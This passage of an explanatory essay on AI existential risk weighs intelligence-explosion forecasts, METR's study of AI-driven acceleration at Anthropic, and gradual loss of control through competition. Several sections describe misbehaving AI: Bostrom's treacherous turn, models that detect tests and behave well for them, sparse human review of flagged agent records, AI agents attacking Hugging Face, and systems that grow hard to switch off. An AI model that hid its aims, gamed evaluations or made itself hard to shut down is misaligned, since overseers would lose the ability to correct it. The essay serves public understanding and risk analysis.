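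*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, and the mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most (54) did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Estimates changed most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine of whom raised theirs while none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

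About 180 people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and only half of them are in these results. Before it began, 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier polls, 70 per cent of American voters and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates had agreed with the same statement. The event therefore can't show how sceptics would respond. Kestin and Soares also wrote the paper, so the speaker helped to evaluate his own talk. They had no comparison group and repeated the questions immediately after the talk, when some people may have felt they should look persuaded. The study suggests that an hour of argument can change the views of sympathetic newcomers, but it doesn't show whether the change lasts or leads them to act.

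### What ChatGPT and the events of 2026 say about the prediction

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had much of what an alarm needs. Millions of people tried it within weeks and knew that others were too. Within a year, researchers' forecasts for HLMI had moved much earlier, and many prominent people in the field had publicly warned of extinction.

This fits Grace's picture of escalating concern better than Yudkowsky's prediction that people's uncertainty would change little until very near the end. He allowed that, shortly before AGI arrived, it might become acceptable to say it was ten or fifteen years away. If AGI arrives soon, he could say that this is what happened, and nobody can yet show that he would be wrong.

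ChatGPT impressed many people in conversation, which was one of the signs that researchers had said they were waiting for. Researchers still disagreed about how much it showed, so Yudkowsky was right that such a sign would not settle the argument. He had assumed that a working AGI, at least, would be unmistakable, but some researchers in the Cybernews poll said that AGI already existed. If researchers can't agree on whether AGI exists, even its arrival may not work as an alarm.

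He also predicted that heads of major AI research groups would still be publicly dismissing fears of catastrophe when AGI was almost ready. Yann LeCun still dismisses these fears, but other leaders now encourage them. By September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Dario Amodei was calling for slower development, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI had signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Embarrassment seems a much smaller obstacle inside the industry than in 2017, although some employees signed the letter anonymously.

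The change has been less dramatic outside the industry. Polls showed little sudden movement over the summer of 2026, and President Trump still dismissed the danger in September, so people waiting for a sign that would convince everyone had not yet seen one.

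## Arguments that AI could advance too fast, or reveal too little, for a timely response

People can safely wait for a convincing sign of danger if AI advances slowly and its dangers show early, but some researchers doubt both conditions. In their view, AI that improves AI could leave governments only months to react, and a dangerous system might behave well until nobody could stop it. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. But OpenAI's figures for its own models suggest a much smaller change, and most of METR's best evidence is secret.

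### Good's argument and the feedback loop

The statistician I. J. Good set out the argument from speed in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He concluded, as Klainerman recounts, that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make. Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

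Good's loop begins with a machine that is already superhuman, but it could begin earlier. Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected AI to speed up programming first, then take over parts of research projects while people set the direction, and finally run whole projects. One professor said that at that last stage "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies will try to remove people from the process.

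In each turn of the loop, AI agents write code, run experiments and find methods that produce a better model from the same number of chips. The company uses those methods to train a new model, then sets thousands of copies of it to work on research. If the new model is a better researcher, the next improvement may come sooner.

It may also come later, because the easiest improvements tend to come first. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in a 2025 analysis for the research organisation Forethought, expressed this as a number, *r*. It is how many times the quality of AI software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. In a simple model, AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and software that is twice as good does research twice as fast. Each doubling then takes

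*2^(1/r − 1)*

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4 months. If *r* is 0.5, they take 24, 48 and 96. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes 12 months. So AI could take over all AI research without causing an explosion.

Nobody has measured *r* for research that AI does alone. In a later Forethought paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden guessed that full automation had roughly a 60 per cent chance of producing more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and a 20 per cent chance of producing more than ten years of progress in that time.

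### What could slow the loop down

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and better software can't quickly produce more of them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes computing power as a limit that could matter more as AI removes other obstacles.

Work that AI cannot do also limits how much it can speed up research. If AI does a share *p* of the research instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research becomes at most 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. A commenter on a post by METR's Thomas Kwa gives an example in which coding takes half of researchers' time. Even infinitely fast coding would then at most double their output. If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly, research could become ten times as fast.

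By the same arithmetic, the more work AI does, the more a company gains by automating what people still do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that sessions with its model Claude spend around 80 per cent of the time waiting for human input. Human work may therefore remain a limit only as long as a company wants people involved, or as long as AI is bad at their part of the job.

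The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much too weak to run away. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculated in September that it would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expected extremely rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, and he admitted that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

### METR's study at Anthropic

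The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers studied the company for 11 weeks at its invitation. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they examined test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

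The public version of METR's report centres on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. METR estimated overall that progress had doubled in speed, but thezvi quotes METR in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as saying that a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

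Lorica reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists some of METR's own doubts. The index may exaggerate how much the models have improved at real work, because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look fast by comparison.

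METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October, although other causes had played a large role in late 2025. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, sceptics replied that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing even faster than its models' abilities. Both claims could be true. If a company's training compute grew fivefold every year, that could explain much of its progress each year, but not why the latest year was faster than the others.

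In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, a far larger effect than METR's figure suggests. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company equally. It also found that AI still mostly assisted researchers and could not yet make the most important contributions on its own. METR saw no obstacle that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study.

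Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Readers therefore have to trust METR, which needs companies' cooperation to do such studies. METR takes no money from AI companies, but Mother Jones reports that one of the study's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it.

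### OpenAI's smaller estimate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) followed on 18 November. The Russian technology site iXBT reports, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), that OpenAI's best models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's version of the same index. Epoch AI estimated a gain of 14 points a year for the leading models of all companies since late 2024. OpenAI's pace was therefore about 17 per cent faster, whereas METR found that Anthropic's had become 90 per cent faster.

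These comparisons use different baselines. METR compared Anthropic's progress with the company's earlier progress. The 14 points describe the whole industry over a period that includes the past year, so any recent acceleration has already raised that number. METR's estimate also shrank when it included other companies. The choice of baseline may therefore explain some of the difference between 17 and 90 per cent, but probably not all of it.

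OpenAI's agents had improved quickly at individual tasks. In October they completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates ranging from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the software that serves finished models to users. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Giving agents more of the tasks they are good at would raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved.

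OpenAI's researchers still credited people with nearly all the central ideas behind its recent models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The exception was GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released the same day as the report. Some people who worked on its initial training had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

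In September, OpenAI wrote that AI research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably lag behind measures of what its agents do. The November figures fit that expectation. The agents' success rate on shorter tasks doubled within seven months, while the models seem to have improved only slightly faster than the industry's trend.

### A forecast for 2027, two warnings and the objections

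The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, responded to METR's report within five days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

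They started from METR's estimates. If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the speed-up, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7, if the causes multiply). Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November was below 4 per cent even in the group's most aggressive model.

The group then used several methods to project when a superhuman researcher would arrive. If recent progress continues at the same pace, that happens by the end of 2027. Projecting the speed-up that staff report from using AI gives mid-2028. The group's full model, in which automation speeds up later progress, gives a median date of February 2027, counting only simulations that match METR's estimate.

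Most of these projections use either METR's estimate or Anthropic's reports about its own staff, so they are not fully independent, and a mistake in those figures would shift several of the dates together. Lifland and his colleagues published quickly and said their modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

The group's forecasts have also moved several times in a year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported in August that the group's dates had hardly changed, but by November the group had brought them forward sharply. Frequent revision is reasonable when new evidence arrives, but it suggests that the 2027 date could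 easily move again.

Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She expects that AI systems that emerged from such a feedback loop could very easily overpower humanity in a conflict. But "naively" is an important qualification, and she agreed that the debate urgently needs much more and better evidence.

Paul Christiano saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, he also said that AI might take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

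Mother Jones calls such short timescales unusual even among people who work on AI safety, most of whom expect the extreme risks to be a few years away. The blogger thezvi shares much of the alarm but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50 per cent. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a realistic possibility.

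In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects to the measurements behind the forecasts. Tests need clear right answers, so they tend to leave out the confusing parts of real work. He compares the forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that agents there can handle only much shorter tasks than the forecasts suggest. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend predicts. His argument draws little on Anthropic, which has not released comparable data, so it can't rule out faster progress there.

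Dean Ball, who recently joined OpenAI but writes Hyperdimensional in a personal capacity, objects to treating every use of AI in AI research as the start of an intelligence explosion. He calls it "weak recursion" when a technology is a key input into its own production, and he thinks AI has long been developed this way. But he agrees that letting AI control the development of its successors, with little practical human oversight, would be a bad idea, and he supports laws against it.

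### Why good behaviour may prove little

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained why a dangerous AI might not give clear signs of its aims while people could still stop it. An AI whose goals conflict with people's has a reason to cooperate while it is weak, because people would shut it down or retrain it if it resisted. Once it is strong enough to succeed, it no longer has that reason and acts on its real goals. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. If he is right, people may not get the early warning that would otherwise greatly weaken the argument from speed.

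Such an AI would need only a goal that people would interfere with and enough understanding of its situation to expect the interference. It would not have to hate anyone. A long record of good behaviour might make the danger worse, because developers who saw their systems becoming more reliable would trust them with more responsibility.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its new model has harmful aims. If a model with good aims passes every test and a model with harmful aims fails half of them, the company should lower its estimate to about 11 per cent after one pass, and to less than 1 per cent after five. But if a model with harmful aims understands that it should pass every test, the estimate should stay at 20 per cent, however many tests the new model passes.

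Pistillo and colleagues report that AI models are increasingly able to recognise when people are testing them and to change their behaviour accordingly. This makes good test results less reassuring, but it does not show that a model has a long-term plan. Bostrom's argument requires a model that has stable goals and can hide them for a long time.

It also requires the model to become good at hiding its goals before anyone catches it hiding them badly. Children usually lie clumsily before they lie well, and AI might too. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July acted while they could still be stopped, and their behaviour alarmed people. This gives some reason to expect warnings. But developers normally train a model to stop any bad behaviour they notice. If this training removes only the obvious cases, later models may seem safer than they are.

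People may also overlook misbehaviour that leaves a record. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's disclosures that its staff read about 50 records of agents' work each week, out of roughly 100,000 that automatic monitors flag. The records staff read are at most about one in a million of all records. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that AI agents with harmful aims could pass those aims on to successors they helped to train. An intelligence explosion would make this harder to catch, because several generations of models might appear before people had properly examined the first.

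### What companies keep to themselves

An AI could surprise the public if its developer kept it secret, even if the AI itself hid nothing. METR's estimate included models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had finished training three of them between July and October. thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up.

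METR compared the public version of a risk report that Anthropic released in August with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

In the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers gave practical reasons why companies might keep their best research models internal. The most common reason, given in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. In ten interviews, researchers said that chips serving customers can't be used for research at the same time. One researcher estimated that $100,000 of computing power might do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries. If that is right, the better AI becomes at research, the less a company gains by selling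 access to it.

Companies also have reasons to be open. In ten interviews, researchers expected the need for revenue and investment to push companies towards releasing their models, and some expected insiders to leak important developments. The law can also force some disclosure. Before its planned share sale, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI, though Cotra thought it already had.

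But Pistillo and colleagues point out that AI companies disclose such information occasionally, mostly voluntarily, and each using its own measures. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted in February that the automation of AI research would happen almost entirely out of public view, with no single recognisable moment to mark it. If so, legislators could be waiting for a sign that has already appeared inside a company.

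### How much time a response would have

Once the danger is widely accepted, people have only until the window for intervention closes to complete their response. Suppose the window closes after the length of tasks that AI can complete has doubled three more times. People would have 12 months to respond if each doubling took four months, and 36 months if each took a year.

Four months is close to the estimates of 4 and 4.5 months that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave in April for METR's measure of task length. The one-year figure simply represents slower progress.

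| Response | Time it takes | If people have 12 months | If people have 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company pauses training | Days or weeks | In time | In time |
| Illinois's audit duty for AI developers | About 18 months | Too late | In time |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement against general-purpose models | About five years | Too late | Too late |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. Suppose the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, and it becomes too late to act once AI can do a task that takes a person a year, or about 2,000 working hours. For a process as long as the AI Act's to finish in time, people would have to accept the danger 15 doublings earlier, when AI could manage only tasks of about four minutes (2,000 hours ÷ 2¹⁵).

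Acceleration and secrecy would both leave less time to respond. Three doublings would take 12 months if each took four months. If the first took four months and each later one took 0.7 times as long as the one before, all three would take less than nine months. If each still took four months but a company's internal models were one doubling ahead of the public models by which people judged the danger, 8 of the 12 months would remain.

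The fastest response in the table, OpenAI's pause of some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face, was also the narrowest. It didn't bind OpenAI's rivals, and OpenAI's leaders could end it whenever they chose. A government could respond almost as fast if a law already gave it the power to stop dangerous training. In the European case, most of the five years went into negotiating the law and waiting for its provisions to apply, and both can happen before legislators agree on how close the danger is.

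This reasoning assumes that the time to respond runs out after three doublings, and there is no evidence for that number. If it ran out after ten, even four-month doublings would leave 40 months. If it ran out before most people accepted the danger, no response would be fast enough.

### The reply that adoption is slow

In the main reply, the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI affects the world only after several slower steps. Someone has to turn a new method into a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change how they work. A hospital, for example, needs to test a diagnostic system, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect these steps to take decades.

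If they are right, the rate at which AI capabilities double is the wrong measure of how soon many harms would arrive. A model that could replace most accountants would not do so as soon as it was finished. Problems would appear first in the places that adopted it early, and other places could learn from them, so even a law that took five years might arrive in time.

They also think people can keep powerful AI under control without being sure of its aims, by limiting what it can access, monitoring it and requiring human approval for important actions. A system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones. They regard deception by AI as an important but ordinary engineering problem. Bostrom argues against this kind of confidence, because a system planning a treacherous turn would take care to do well in the minor tasks.

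The reply is convincing for hospitals and accountants, but less so for AI companies, which can use a new model as soon as it works. In October the average OpenAI researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day, 11 times as much as in May. A feedback loop inside an AI company wouldn't depend on how quickly customers adopt AI, and neither did the attack on Hugging Face by agents. Slow adoption also offers less protection if people lose control gradually, by coming to depend on systems that seem to work well.

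Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that an AI that is brilliant at AI research but confined to a data centre has little power over the world. It would still need chips, factories, money and people's cooperation, and its opponents would have AI too. Cotra expects AI that has been through the loop to overcome such obstacles by quickly developing new weapons. The two sides may disagree most deeply about how much power intelligence alone could give an AI, and studies of research speed can't resolve that.

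### What evidence would separate the two views

Other parts of the dispute are easier to test. Companies could give each new model the same sample of real research tasks to find out whether test results carry over to real work. OpenAI did not know whether its agents had improved or its researchers had chosen easier tasks for them, and using the same tasks each time would remove that problem.

Repeating METR's study every few months, at several companies and with less redaction, would help show whether the loop is accelerating. If the speed-up from AI rose from 1.7 to 3 while the number of chips hardly grew, Naam's view that the loop is far too weak would be hard to defend. If agents did more and more of the research but the speed-up stayed near 1.7, that would suggest chips or human judgement were limiting progress.

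The AI Futures Project says that if companies still depend on human researchers in the second half of 2028, without having deliberately slowed down, nearly all of its simple projections will have been too early. But if the projections are right, anyone who waits until then for proof will respond too late.

The premise that an AI could conceal its aims is the hardest to test, because a trustworthy AI and one waiting for a chance to misbehave would both behave well. Further clumsy attempts at deception by weak models would support the view that warning signs will appear before AI becomes dangerous. To be confident that a model that never misbehaves is trustworthy, researchers would need a way to identify its aims from its internal workings, and they would first have to show that the method works on models whose aims they already know.

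## Arguments that people could lose control gradually, through competition

People could lose control of their future even if AI improves slowly and every system does what its owner asks. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition will favour AI systems that spread in ways that harm people. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors argue that companies and governments will have less reason to serve people once they no longer need people's work. Both give good reasons to expect organisations to hand many decisions to AI, but it is harder to show that people could not take those decisions back.

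### Natural selection without biology

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from three conditions for natural selection identified by the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must differ (variation), later individuals must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some kinds must spread faster than others (differential fitness). None of these conditions requires genes, so they can also apply to ideas, web browsers or AI.

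AI seems to meet all three conditions for natural selection. Companies train different models, and customers adapt them further, so an army's agents will differ from an advertiser's. Developers reuse the code, data and methods of successful models and imitate those of competitors. Customers buy some models in large numbers and abandon others.

The disputed step is that competition will favour selfish traits. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an AI spread at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends this. Suppose a company uses two equally good systems. Staff can easily switch off the first, but the second runs so many daily operations that switching it off would stop the business. When the company needs to save money, it will probably drop the first, leaving it with a system that is hard to switch off, though nobody wanted one. Similarly, an agent with the rule "don't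 get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", and may earn more.

Even a small advantage adds up. Suppose 1 per cent of agents have the looser rule, and in each generation their number grows 1.1 times as fast as that of the others. After *n* generations, the ratio of loose to strict agents is

*(1/99) × 1.1ⁿ,*

which reaches 1 after about 48 generations. With a new generation every month, that takes four years. But if customers noticed the lawbreaking and avoided those agents, so that the factor was 0.9 instead of 1.1, they would almost disappear in the same period.

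Hendrycks also expects people to give up oversight voluntarily. They check everything an AI produces at first, but stop after months without finding a mistake. A company whose AI has written good advertisements from detailed instructions may start asking for whole campaigns, and later give the AI a bank account and the power to hire staff. As evidence that competition already erodes safety, he points out that people could inspect the rules Deep Blue followed, whereas today's language models learn abilities that their developers did not foresee. More recently, Anthropic has automated much of its oversight. Automatic monitors still check its agents' work, but staff read only a tiny fraction of the records that the monitors flag.

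Hendrycks argues that cooperation might protect people, but only while they have something to offer. Even selfish individuals help those who can return the favour. But humans rarely cooperate with ravens, and far more capable AIs might likewise gain more from cooperating with one another than with us.

His definition of selfishness is so broad that it often covers an AI that simply takes over a task and leaves someone jobless, and it could even cover a supermarket scanner. Evidence that AI is replacing workers therefore supports only the mildest version of his conclusion, and doesn't show that competition will produce AI that deceives people or seeks power.

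### Selection by breeders and customers

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025) accepts that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but denies that selfishness follows. He points out that dogs meet them too, yet most dogs are friendly because breeders chose friendly ones. He argues that selection tends to produce selfishness only when it is blind. People decide which AI models to develop and release, much as farmers decide which animals breed, so he considers AI domesticated.

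Competition between companies need not change this. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers want safety. The security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt the airline Pan Am. Boudry adds that even hostile governments have no use for weapons that turn on their makers.

This reply is strong when a fault is visible to customers and harms them. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, much as a breeder might stop breeding from a dog that bites. The reply is weaker when customers don't notice a fault or when it harms someone else. Hendrycks notes that people train AI by rewarding answers they believe are right, so a model can succeed by telling them what they already think. A company might also be happy with an AI that finds legal loopholes, even if this harms the public. Boudry himself mentions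 that breeders have selected some dogs for aggression.

Boudry and Hendrycks agree that letting superintelligent AIs compete without human control could be very dangerous, but they disagree about whether people will keep that control. METR found in October 2026 that AI still mostly assisted Anthropic's researchers, which suggests that people still shaped AI the way breeders shape dogs. That comparison will become less reassuring if AI takes over more of the work of designing its successors.

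### Why economies, states and cultures serve people

Kulveit and colleagues make an argument that would apply even if AI were not selfish. They say people influence large institutions deliberately, through votes, strikes, boycotts and choices about what to buy, but also because institutions need people to function. This second influence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

In the economy, for example, someone can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because she earns wages too. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. If AI did most of the work, most people would lose their main source of income, and with it much of their influence over what companies produce.

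States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator depends on police officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated police might never refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can neglect its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. However, Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is, so established institutions can survive a shift to oil income.

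The argument about culture is more speculative. Harmful ideas have always needed living people to spread them, which limited the damage they could do. AI systems could create ideas and pass them on to one another. The best example so far is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users published their conversations with it, and these became training data for later models. A few lines of text could then make even other companies' models behave like Sydney. But Sydney did little harm, and it spread because people found it fascinating, so it doesn't show that ideas can spread without people.

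These institutions might not be able to correct one another. If machines take people's jobs, a government can tax the companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then rely on the government for money, and they would have less influence over it because it would no longer depend on their taxes.

### An insurer, its rivals and the government

Suppose an insurer called Aspen pays 200 people €50,000 a year each to assess claims. It starts using an AI system that costs €1 million a year. At first the assessors check every decision the AI makes, but after a year they correct only one in 500, so Aspen keeps 20 of them for difficult cases. It saves €8 million a year (180 × €50,000 − €1 million), which goes to its owners. Aspen could still go back to human assessors within weeks, because its former assessors know the work and many are looking for jobs. But Aspen's manager sees no reason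 to, since the AI makes fewer mistakes than the assessors did.

Aspen then cuts its prices by €20 per customer to attract business, which passes the whole saving on to its customers. Its four rivals have to match the new price, so they replace their assessors too, and their customers also gain. An insurer that went back to human assessors would have to charge €20 more than its rivals or lose €8 million a year, so each manager can truthfully say that her company had no choice. In practice, all five would have to go back together, probably because a law required it.

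The officials who supervise insurers can't review millions of automated decisions, so the government buys an AI system to do it. This works well, and a minister introduces a similar system to decide who receives disability benefits. Taxpayers save money, and applicants get an answer in minutes instead of months. Meanwhile, young people have stopped training as assessors because they see no future in it. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. If training takes three years and requires experienced teachers, the government would need at least three years to restore human decisions, however much it spent.

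The managers compared error rates and prices, the minister compared waiting times, and each made a sensible choice. An opponent would have had to object to a particular purchase, when every purchase looked like an improvement. Nobody ever decided that people should stop judging claims and benefits. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as a process with no single agent or defining event behind it.

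But voters could still pass a law to restore human assessors, so automating one profession is not a permanent loss of control. A permanent loss would require similar changes across most of the economy, and also in the police, courts and civil service that would have to enforce such a law.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described the general problem in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. When cars were new, for example, a British royal commission thought their most serious problem was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

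Aspen's customers face the same dilemma. In the first year, going back would take weeks, but there is no evidence of harm. Suppose it emerges ten years later that the AI systems wrongly reject most claims for one rare illness. Everyone may immediately accept that this is a problem, but by then a response takes more than three years. The response time grew while people waited for evidence that would persuade them.

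Dependence can develop quickly. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun to use AI in some colonoscopies. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4 per cent of those done without AI. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients may explain some of the fall.

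*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that AI could become embedded in society in ways that people can't reverse. But changes that seem irreversible are often just difficult to reverse. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes how sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate can keep an inferior technology in use. His example of American railways shows that people can still switch. The railways once used more than twenty incompatible track widths and eventually replaced them with one standard, and the Civil War sped up the change.

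Collingridge advised favouring choices that people can correct later. Aspen could have human assessors decide a random 5 per cent of claims, which would preserve their skills and reveal where they and the AI disagree. This would take ten assessors and cost €500,000 a year, or €1.25 per customer. Competition might discourage Aspen from spending even that much, but a law requiring all five insurers to do the same would remove the disadvantage. Such a law would cost far less than rebuilding the profession, but legislators would have to pass it before they had proof that it was needed.

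### Why acceptance could come late when nothing is hidden

Aspen has no secrets and its AI isn't deceiving anyone, but people could still be slow to object because the benefits are immediate and easy to measure, while the losses are small, delayed and spread among many people. Each customer saves €20 this year but loses the chance to argue with a human assessor about a claim she may never make. If she chooses a more expensive insurer in protest, she pays the extra cost herself and changes almost nothing.

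Rising wages might also mislead workers about how AI will eventually affect them. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified projection, inspired by the work of the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI gradually takes over every task. Wages rise for years, then collapse before automation is complete. Because the projection assumes that AI will eventually do every task, it shows only that wages can rise before AI displaces workers.

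The people who object may also lose influence. If cautious companies started with half of a market and lost a tenth of their sales to their rivals each year, after ten years they would have about 17 per cent of the market (0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.17) and less money to spend on lobbying. A country that restricts AI could fall behind other countries in the same way. Public concern could grow while the organisations most willing to act on it became weaker.

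### Whether people would resist

Jedlička objects that such scenarios treat people as passive. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse, and leave out the resistance each loss would provoke. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI, and others have staged hunger strikes or tried to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data. AI also threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers.

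If he is right, open conflict could make the danger widely accepted long before people lose control. The local votes against data centres in November 2026 support his view. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to develop differently because their institutions differ, which makes a single, gradual loss of control worldwide less likely.

But resistance doesn't always work. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also expects people whose jobs depend on AI to form a bloc that defends it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI surveillance would let governments stop protests before they became effective. Resistance is therefore more likely to succeed early, while employers still need the strikers and governments still need human police.

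### Whether human work would keep its value

A common objection to predictions of mass unemployment comes from the theory of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. Even if AI is better than people at everything, people can still do useful work as long as AI's time is scarce.

Suppose an AI system can produce 100 designs or 20 meals in an hour, while a person can produce one design or two meals. The AI is better at both, but it gives up five designs for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a design. If designs sell for €10 each, a meal cooked by the AI effectively costs €50. A person who cooks can charge anything below that and earn up to €100 an hour, so better AI could make people richer.

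Comparative advantage protects people's wages only if AI's time remains expensive. If companies build so many chips that an hour of AI time costs only €20, the AI can cook a meal for €1, and a person who cooks two meals an hour can earn at most €2. The person still has a comparative advantage in cooking, but may not be able to live on the wage. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could drive up the price of the land and energy people need.

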